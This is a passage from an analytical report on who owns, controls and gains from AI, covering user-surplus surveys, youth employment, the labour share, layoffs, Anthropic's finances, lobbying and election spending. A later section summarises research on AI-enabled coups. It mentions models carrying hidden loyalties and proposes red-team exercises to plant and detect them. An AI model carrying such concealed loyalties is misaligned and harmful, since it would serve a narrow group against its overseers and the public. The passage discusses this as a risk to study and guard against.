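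UBS found that the moonshot group's wealth had grown by 19.3% a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires in general. This is weaker evidence of the rewards of such bets than it seems, because someone who staked a fortune on a failed technology may no longer be a billionaire and so wouldn't appear in the comparison.

AI shares then fell in the autumn of 2026. In mid-November, two days before Anthropic's planned listing, Barmann called it "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory". The latest Federal Reserve figures above are from the first quarter, and UBS has usually valued fortunes in the spring, so both sets of figures probably overstate what the rich have now.

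The fall probably made little difference to wealth inequality. Federal Reserve figures imply that American households owned about $172 trillion in late 2025. If a fall in share prices destroyed $5 trillion of that, and the richest 1% bore 54% of the loss, in line with their share of publicly traded stock, their share of household wealth would drop from 31.7% to about 31.0%. They would be $2.7 trillion poorer, but nobody else would be richer. The fall also left shareholder voting power unchanged, so Zuckerberg has the same majority of votes at Meta as before.

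### What would show how concentrated control is

Estimates of who owns AI are much better than estimates of who controls it. For control over compute, the most useful evidence would be the contracts between developers and cloud companies. If Amazon or Google could cut off Anthropic's computing at short notice, they would have far more power over it than their non-voting shares suggest. They would have much less power if the contracts guaranteed supply for a decade.

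Researchers would need dated test results for models that developers use internally but haven't released. They could then use Raschka's method to measure how far the models available to the public lag behind those internal models, as well as how far Kimi lags behind Claude. They would also need usage figures from all sellers to see how many customers depend on each developer, because marketplaces such as OpenRouter cover only a small part of the market.

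Outsiders have the most difficulty observing whether the bodies meant to restrain executives ever do so. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation could publish the decisions they had blocked or changed, and whether management had accepted the result. Without a record of disagreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a trust that has never refused anything agrees with the founders or has learned that refusing is pointless.

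## Who has gained from AI so far

The evidence on who has gained from AI so far comes mainly from surveys of users, payroll records, and companies' share prices and accounts. Concentrated ownership alone doesn't show who has gained, because a founder can control an AI company, and be very rich on paper, before the company has made any profit.

### What users would accept to stop

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of what they gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked Americans how much money would persuade them to stop using AI. After exclusions, the sample was 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each respondent considered one offer to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

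One yes or no says little about one person. But because the sums were random, the people who saw $20 should resemble the people who saw $200, and the share refusing each sum shows how values are spread across all users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these shares. The median value is the sum that half of users would refuse, and the average value is the area under the curve up to $500. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. They multiplied it by the number of American users aged 18 to 64, which they took from a separate survey, and by 12 months:

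$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

This is an estimate of consumer surplus, even for people with a paid subscription. Nguyen explains why in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the results. Someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it, and takes that saving into account when deciding whether to accept the money.

### A large total from a small group of users

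The median value was only $11.48, less than a tenth of the average.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly total, using the average | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total, using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The $16 billion is what the total would be if every user valued AI as much as the typical user does. It is not a better estimate of the actual total, because the gains of enthusiastic users are as real as anyone else's. The half of users who value AI least would each accept $11.48 or less, so together they receive at most $8 billion of the $172 billion, or under 5%.

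At the other end, 12% of respondents refused even $500. If 12% of all users count as $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half of the total. This part of the estimate rests on roughly 33 refusals, because only about 270 people in the March survey saw the $500 offer. Capping their value at $500 may make the total too low, since some of these people would also have refused $1,000. The curve may make the total too high, because the published average and median imply a curve on which about 17% of users would refuse $500, more than the 12% who did.

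The gains became less lopsided between the two surveys, as the average rose by 27% while the median more than tripled. Regular users had a median value about $37 a month higher than infrequent users, but a college degree made no clear difference and income made little. The small effect of income is surprising, because $50 matters less to a rich person, who might be expected to demand more. The benefits of chatbots seem to depend more on how often people use them than on their income.

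### How far to trust the answers

No respondent received any money or gave up anything, and people may refuse a hypothetical $50 that they would accept in cash. The respondents also came from Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members may be keener on AI than other users. Careless answers of the kind Mercer found seem to have been rare, since nobody claimed to use an AI tool that the researchers had invented, and 99.7% passed an attention check.

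A harder problem is that the offer covered AI at work, where 49% of respondents used it. A programmer who refuses $500 may be protecting her salary, in which case part of what the survey counts as her gain as a consumer is really her gain as a worker. Respondents also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might refuse $100 for fear of falling behind her classmates, but lose much less if the whole class stopped. Adding up such answers overstates the class's total gain.

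The total also leaves out gains to people over 64, and respondents may not have thought of the AI inside search engines and customer service. It does not include people who benefit from AI without using it, either. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI assisted the radiologists. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

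Nguyen estimates the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth came from additional users. Late adopters may have less use for AI than early ones did, or the fall may be chance variation between samples.

### Surplus compared with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue and conclude that users receive most of the gains. This resembles Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep very little of the value they create.

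However, the revenue figure is weak because it is a forecast for 2025, published in the middle of that year by the research firm Gartner, and it leaves out sales to businesses. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the consumer figure for all companies in a year. But businesses presumably value AI at more than they pay for it, and the survey leaves out most of that surplus. Revenue also overstates what owners keep, because companies have costs. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary users pay little for what they get, but it doesn't show how AI's total gains are divided between owners and everyone else.

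### Jobs and the first rung of the ladder

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, reports that from 2022 to 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those firms had added jobs as had cut them. Imas cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

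Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

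The 19% gap combines a fall of about 11% in the number of young workers in the most exposed jobs with a rise of about 10% in less exposed jobs, both from November 2022 to June 2026. It does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap seems to have widened mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, rather than because more young workers left or lost their jobs.

Some details suggest that AI contributed to the declines. They were concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Employment held steady or rose where people use AI as an assistant. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which chatbots reproduce well, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice.

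The timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the decline in hiring. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only that November, and early chatbots could replace few people. Imas describes research by Frank and colleagues in which unemployment risk in these occupations was already rising in early 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which may have reduced hiring. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

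Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. When they compared workers within the same firms, they found a clear effect only from 2024 onward. Imas finds that date more plausible, since the models were much better by then. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

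Evidence from other sources is also divided. A study of 62 million American workers' résumés found that firms hired fewer juniors after adopting generative AI, compared with firms that did not adopt it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots treated young workers no differently from other workplaces. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations since 2024, but it's unclear by how much.

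### Pay and productivity

Workers who kept their jobs have seen little change in pay that anyone can trace to AI. The American payroll records show no clear effect on base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Danish chatbot users earned no more than non-users.

A study of more than 12,000 European firms, which Imas also summarises, found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average and led to higher pay per employee, without reducing employment. These results may be more positive than the Danish study's because the European data start in 2019 and so mostly cover older kinds of AI, which firms may have used differently. It is less likely that Danish firms shared the gains among all their staff, which would have hidden them in a comparison of users with non-users, because Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces and found no effect on total pay where employers promoted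 chatbots.

Economists also disagree about whether AI has made the American economy more productive. Brynjolfsson estimated that output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average, and attributed part of the increase to AI. Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, accepted this view in March 2026. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution to productivity growth in 2025 at only 0.01 percentage points. Estimates from a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs fell in between. Their firms' revenue figures implied gains of about 0.8% in finance and skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services, though the executives believed the gains were much larger.

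### Why a record low for labour may owe little to AI

American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, Main Street Independent reported. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) added in its headline that this was the first time since 1929. The records begin in 1929, so the headline doesn't mean that workers' share was lower that year.

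The US labour share began falling long before chatbots existed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 63.9% for early 2000 and 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. The older figure comes from a 2017 release and the bureau revises its data, so the 11-point difference is approximate. ChatGPT was released nearly 23 years into that 26-year period. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) gives the usual explanations for the decline: automation, globalisation and weaker unions. AI might continue the trend towards automation, which began before it.

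The latest falls have other causes too. The bureau's measure dropped by 0.9 points in one quarter, faster than companies could plausibly reorganise their work around AI. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter, and Groundwork Collaborative's *Trump’s Policies Punish Working Families As Corporations Cash Out* (2026) links the rise to tariff refunds. The group campaigns against those policies, but its explanation makes sense because a refund adds to a company's profit without adding to wages.

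By a rough calculation, the profits of AI developers are too small to explain even one percentage point of the decline. In an economy of $30 trillion, the figure Axios (2026) uses, one point of income is $300 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter sales would come to about $68 billion over a full year, and it made an operating loss that quarter. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn far more, and their profits might explain part of the recent decline.

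The data-centre boom can also lower the labour share without enriching anyone. Gross domestic income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips lose their value within a few years. As companies install more chips, replacing them takes up more of gross income, leaving a smaller share for pay and profit combined.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. By its count, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They attributed 54,836 to AI in all of 2025 and 12,742 in 2024, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026 as layoffs surge* (2026).

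Over the same eleven months, though, announced job cuts of all kinds fell by 41% to 692,510, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). More than half of the drop came from government, which had made unusually deep cuts the year before. Even so, a wave of AI layoffs large enough to transform the job market should have pushed the total up.

The monthly numbers are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. Companies' use of AI can't have changed that much from month to month, so the numbers probably reflect a few large announcements. In November, for instance, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

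Managers have a reason to blame AI for layoffs, because replacing staff with AI makes a company look modern, whereas admitting that it hired too many people during the pandemic makes it look badly run. SIEPR thinks some of these layoffs correct that over-hiring and others free up cash to spend on AI, which doesn't mean AI is doing the work. It cites Altman, who has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which is that a credible plan should name the work AI will change.

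The label may be becoming more accurate. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that the employers citing AI in November included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms, and that Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said they were connecting it to long-term plans. Layoff announcements also miss the harm with the strongest evidence, the loss of graduate jobs, because employers don't have to announce that they have stopped recruiting graduates.

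### What shareholders have gained and what companies have earned

Shareholders have gained mostly from rising share prices rather than from AI developers' profits. According to research that Imas cites, investors would have made 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release by buying shares in companies whose workers' tasks AI could most easily do and betting against companies whose workers' tasks it could least easily do. No company could have earned much from ChatGPT that quickly, so investors were guessing that employers would eventually profit from it.

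Anthropic shows how far a company's valuation can exceed its earnings. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, the largest sum any company has raised by going public, and that its shares rose on the first day. In October, Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) had reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, but the price range Anthropic published in November implied about $1.25 trillion. Even at the lower valuation, Anthropic would eventually have to earn $100 billion a year to give investors an ordinary return of 8%.

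Anthropic's third-quarter loss was about $23 billion, but almost $22 billion was a non-cash accounting charge. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was just over half a billion dollars. In September the company had expected its second "adjusted" operating profit in a row. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, notes that the company's 80% profit margin excluded the cost of training models. A film studio could report similar margins if it counted the cost of running cinemas but not the cost of making films.

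Anthropic also has about $900 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing, with roughly half due before the end of 2030. That is about $110 billion a year, well above its current sales. Phillips notes that the company has paid for much of its computing so far by selling stakes to suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet. Some of the suppliers' AI revenue therefore depends on money they invested. The people who have certainly gained are those who sold shares at high prices and the owners of companies paid in cash.

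When shareholders spend, part of their wealth reaches other people. American households' net worth grew by 5% in 2025 after inflation. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, cites an estimate that rising wealth produced about half of that year's growth in consumer spending. Restaurants and builders benefit from this spending even if they never use AI. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, thinks AI accounts for about a third of American growth in 2026, largely through building data centres and power plants. Both effects could fade or reverse. Econbrowser calculated that if household wealth merely stopped growing, growth in consumer spending would slow by about one percentage point.

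### Which countries use AI and which attract the money

AI use is spread much more widely among countries than investment in AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share of people using AI at 61% in Singapore, 54% in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. But American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, 83% of the world total, while Singapore's received $1.8 billion. A country's people can evidently use AI heavily without owning much of the industry. The investment figures exclude state funds, which matter a great deal in China.

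AI adoption rises with a country's income per person, so the countries that most need cheap expertise use AI least. The same pattern appears within Europe, where the study of European firms found that 36% had adopted AI in countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, compared with 28% in Romania and Bulgaria. Imas also cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. AI may help the least skilled most when researchers give it to everyone, as in the workplace trials, yet still widen gaps if better-paid people use it more.

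Access may not be enough either. In a Kenyan experiment, 640 small-business owners received either an AI adviser or a written guide. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse. SIEPR explains that the weaker owners tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. In an experiment in Argentina, an AI assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated adults. Those adults were all given the same problem to solve, whereas the Kenyans had to decide for themselves what to ask and which answers to trust.

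The American adoption rate of 28.3% is also about half the 56% that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used, so the two sources must use different definitions of a user. The lower rate would reduce the calculated consumer surplus from $172 billion to $87 billion, though a stricter definition would probably also select people who value AI more.

### The best-measured gain and the missing data

Shareholders' gains are the best measured, because listed shares have a market price. It is harder to tell how much of that price is due to AI when a company has other businesses, such as Alphabet's advertising or Amazon's retail. Both companies could partly answer this by reporting their AI profits separately, after deducting the cost of training models and replacing chips.

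To measure how much users gain, researchers could pay people to give up chatbots and check that they did. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues themselves want tests based on actual behaviour. Some of these tests should cover whole classes or offices, to show how much of the value comes from keeping up with others. Adoption surveys in different countries would also need to define a user in the same way.

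There is good data on workers' pay and employment, but not on how AI affects them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, which would show early whether the job losses were spreading beyond beginners. To find the cause of those losses, researchers would need to link payrolls, including bonuses, to records of how much each employer uses AI. They could then see whether hiring and pay changed after employers started using AI, and whether the labour share fell most in the industries that used it most.

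## Whether concentrated ownership makes AI more harmful

Even if taxes and dividends spread the income from AI evenly, critics would still have reasons to object to a few people owning the industry. The owners could overcharge for AI, buy political influence or take risks that endanger everyone else. They might eventually need the public so little that they could ignore it. Having fewer owners would make some of these dangers worse but others easier to manage.

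### Why some workers earn more under a monopoly

A monopolist usually harms its customers by selling less and charging more. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask how an AI monopoly would affect workers. In their model, one industry makes AI and another combines AI with human work to make everything else. AI can fully replace some workers, such as translators and customer-service agents, but not engineers and other AI builders, whom both industries want to hire. A third group, including nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its pay grows in line with total output.

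An employer who can buy a page of translation from an AI system for $5 won't pay a translator more than that. As long as firms use both, replaceable workers therefore earn the same as the price of AI that does the same work. Competition forces developers to sell AI at cost, so each improvement lowers both the price and translators' pay. A monopolist keeps the price above cost, so translators can charge more too. But workers who build AI do worse under a monopoly, because a monopolist makes less AI and hires fewer of them.

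Jackson and Kanik simulate a simple version with equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders and nobody in the third group. Suppose one worker of each kind earns $50,000 before AI arrives. Once AI is four times as productive as when firms first began to use it, the model's equations give these results:

| | Before AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable worker | $50,000 | $25,000 | $34,700 |
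| AI builder | $50,000 | $100,000 | $72,100 |
| Monopolist's profit | – | $0 | $11,800 |
| Total | $100,000 | $125,000 | $118,600 |

Without redistribution, the replaceable worker is $9,700 better off under the monopoly. But competition produces $6,400 more in total, and a government could redistribute income to make both workers better off than under the monopoly. It could take $25,000 from the builder under competition, restoring the replaceable worker to $50,000 and leaving the builder with $75,000. Under a monopoly that pays no tax, guaranteeing the replaceable worker $50,000 would leave the builder with only $56,800. Taxing only the monopolist would not yet pay for this guarantee, because the profit of $11,800 is less than the $15,300 the replaceable worker has lost. The profit would be enough once AI was about six times as productive as at the start.

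Retraining translators as engineers wouldn't narrow the pay gap in this model. Engineers' pay would fall, but so would the price of AI, and the remaining translators' pay would fall with it. Those who retrained would still gain. If replaceable workers can also help build AI, their pay eventually stops falling and grows with output again, unless AI can do their share of the building too.

The case against monopoly therefore depends on a government that redistributes. In a country that never does, breaking up an AI monopoly would hurt the workers most exposed to AI. Jackson and Kanik also assume that taxes on wages don't change how much people work, and they leave open whether a monopolist would invest more in research. No company has a monopoly on AI models today. Chipmaking is much closer to a monopoly, and expensive chips should protect translators in the same way that expensive AI would.

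Concentration among employers could instead lower pay. In one example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), human firms stay small because people become harder to coordinate as a firm grows. Once AI coordinates well enough, an AI firm produces more per worker the larger it gets, until it can undercut every human employer. Those employers disappear, and wages fall to whatever people could get without them. Even a small employer can hold up wages by competing for staff, so its closure can reduce them by more than its share of output would suggest.

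### Lobbying and election money

Concentrated ownership also gives each owner more reason to lobby the government that is supposed to redistribute the gains. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost AI companies $1 billion in total. If three companies share the market equally, each would lose $333 million and could justify spending millions to fight the rule on its own. If a thousand companies share it equally, each would lose $1 million and would rather leave the lobbying to others. Trade associations partly solve this problem, which is why farmers have a lot of political influence even though there are many of them.

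OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million for the first quarter, but that total covers 11 technology,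 social media and AI companies and their trade associations, which also lobby on many issues other than AI.

These sums are small for the industry. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter, so the companies could easily spend far more if they thought it would work.

They and their executives have spent more on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The money came from two networks with opposing aims:

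- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains.

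The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, much of it in one New York district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much in this race, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Both sides relied on a few rich backers. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million, almost as much as all the AI super PACs combined spent on congressional races.

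Voters often couldn't tell that AI was the issue. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A win for either candidate would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules.

There is little evidence that the money has changed federal law. Leading the Future's main goal is a national rule that overrides state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a version of this in July 2025, just before the network started. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The following June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes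 three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way to pass a law.

Super PAC money may influence lawmakers without visibly changing a vote. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the power of cryptocurrency super PACs, which the AI networks imitate, comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A senator who quietly drops a bill because an opponent might receive $10 million leaves no record of the reason. That fear has probably faded since November, when many of the candidates the networks supported lost.

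Companies can also get their way through stricter rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulation because it created the rules. A $10 million safety report is a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. We therefore can't measure the industry's influence only by how strict the laws are, though the unequal burden doesn't prove that requiring the report is bad policy or that Anthropic's concern about safety is insincere.

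### The oil-state analogy

Companies lobby governments that still depend on voters and taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) warns about what happens when that dependence ends. A government funded by income tax has a practical reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to do so, because its income depends less on how productive its citizens are. Many such countries treat their ordinary citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives with far higher stakes, because both states and companies could earn their income from machines instead of people.

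Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar outcome as a tail risk, improbable but very serious. In this scenario, human-level AI concentrates the world economy and then breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks human-level AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, that such a loss of influence could happen without anyone planning it. Companies respond to people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles one by one, companies and governments would have less and less reason to respond. The changes would reinforce each other. For example, companies with few employees could lobby for laws that make it easier to replace people, and governments that collected more tax from those companies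 than from wages would have less reason to refuse.

This argument applies even if ownership is not concentrated. Ten thousand small firms could replace their workers as thoroughly as five large ones, and competition would make it hard for any firm to keep its workers. But if the public owned shares in those firms, people who lost their jobs would still have an income and perhaps a vote in how the firms behaved.

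Norway is the best-known counterexample to the oil-state analogy. It found large oil reserves in 1969, saved much of the revenue in a public fund, and has remained a democracy with good schools and hospitals. Canada and Australia also export large amounts of oil, gas or minerals without becoming dictatorships. All three had working courts, parties and elections before most of the money arrived, as most rich countries would with AI. The resource curse may also be overstated, since bad government may leave a country dependent on oil by keeping it from developing other industries. One reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse, and thought that AI capable of automating a whole economy would escape human control anyway.

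Norway's success is a poor guide to a country whose citizens have no economic role, because Norwegians still work and their government needs them as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers. Qatar may be a closer precedent, because foreigners do most of the work there and oil and gas pay for most public spending. Its citizens receive generous benefits but have little power over their rulers. Rulers who don't need the public might still keep it comfortable, perhaps because that is cheaper than putting down unrest.

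### Seizing power with few accomplices

A ruler who wants to take power by force needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development. Forethought's summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, describes three main dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal only to the people at the top, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have abilities that nobody else has. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

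Employees have power over a company that needs them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. A company whose work was done mostly by AI would face no such threat, whoever was in charge.

A plotter would still need a large lead over everyone else. Rival companies and other governments would have powerful AI too, and open-weight models have been only months behind the best public ones. That is less reassuring if AI starts to improve so fast that a few months' lead is decisive. Davidson and colleagues want developers to ban such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy critical AI systems from more than one independent supplier, which would be impossible if only one company were left.

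### Who can stop a risky decision

Even owners with no political ambitions may take risks at other people's expense. Suppose releasing a model has a 90% chance of earning its owners $10 billion and a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of damage to outsiders. If the owners never have to pay for the damage, their expected gain is $9 billion. The expected damage to outsiders is $20 billion, so counting only these effects, the two groups together have an expected loss of $11 billion.

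Spreading the shares more widely wouldn't remove the temptation, because ordinary shareholders would face it too. Founder control mainly affects who can block a decision. At Meta, no group of shareholders can overrule Zuckerberg. But a founder whom investors can't dismiss is also free to give up profit for safety. Founder control therefore makes the company's caution depend heavily on one person's character.

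Adding more companies can increase the risk that someone releases a dangerous model. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging such a model to be safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 92% with fifty, because a single mistake is enough. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

The risk falls instead when a release needs several people's consent. If three independent judges must all approve, and each has the same 5% chance of error, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 in 8,000. In practice, judges who share information and incentives will often make the same mistake, so the benefit is smaller. Still, giving an outside regulator a veto adds a check on dangerous models, unlike giving another company the ability to release them, which removes a check.

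### The security case for few owners

Dangerous abilities are also easier to guard when few companies have them. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or fix a fault. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, train away the safeguards and use the model in private. Each extra company with a powerful closed model is another target for thieves. Inspecting five frontier developers would also be much easier for regulators than inspecting dozens.

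Keeping models closed delays misuse more than it prevents it, since open-weight models reach similar cybersecurity skills within months. The delay helps mainly if software companies use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools.

Having few owners creates security problems too. If most hospitals and power companies depended on one model, a hidden flaw in it could affect them all. A few large firms may be easy to inspect, but they can afford the best lobbyists. And closed models leave the public dependent on their owners' judgement. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* argues that concentrated AI could undermine human rights and that the solution is to make AI available to everyone.

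A developer could let courts, legislative auditors and independent researchers use its best model under security controls, without publishing the weights. That would make it harder for a small group to keep the model's abilities to itself, without giving those abilities to criminals. It would not address high prices or unequal wealth.

### Whether public ownership would disperse power

If the public owned a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, as Sanders proposes, someone would have to vote the shares. If the president's appointees did, one politician could gain more influence over the industry than any founder has now, since each founder controls at most one developer. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state among the likely coup plotters. The government would also lose money whenever it restricted the companies it partly owned. And if it came to rely on their profits instead of taxes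 on wages, it would look more like the oil states in Drago and Laine's analogy.

Non-voting shares would avoid this but leave the founders in charge. An independent fund whose trustees no single president could replace could be a middle option. If the fund paid its income directly to citizens, the government would still have to ask them for taxes.

One clear advantage of state ownership over founder control is that voters can remove a government. That advantage is only as strong as the country's elections, courts and press. State ownership could disperse power over AI in a democracy where these institutions work well, but it would give a dictator more power.

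### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Freelance translation would be a good place to test the monopoly argument. If a developer raised its prices and translators' rates rose soon after, that would support Jackson and Kanik's claim that AI prices set the pay of replaceable workers. Economists could also repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of closed and open-weight prices to see whether developers have begun to keep more of the savings from each improvement.

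Researchers could measure political influence by comparing how votes changed among lawmakers a super PAC targeted and similar lawmakers it ignored. They would also need interviews or internal messages to find out which bills lawmakers never introduced. Congress overriding state AI laws despite clear public opposition would be stronger evidence of influence than any spending total.

Changes in public budgets would help test the oil-state analogy. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If that share fell sharply and the government then neglected schools and health care, Drago and Laine would have a much stronger case. The comparison with Norway would fit better if spending held up and elections still changed policy. Researchers can study the risk of secret loyalties much sooner, by having one team plant them in a model and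 another team try to find them.

It is harder to test whether concentrated ownership makes AI safer, because there are few frontier developers and few serious accidents. If developers also had to report near misses, researchers would have more data and could see whether companies with independent directors had fewer than those controlled by a founder. For open-weight models, investigators could record which models attackers used and whether attacks increased after a major release. They would need the same information about defenders, since a model that helps criminals break into ten companies might help a thousand others repair their software.

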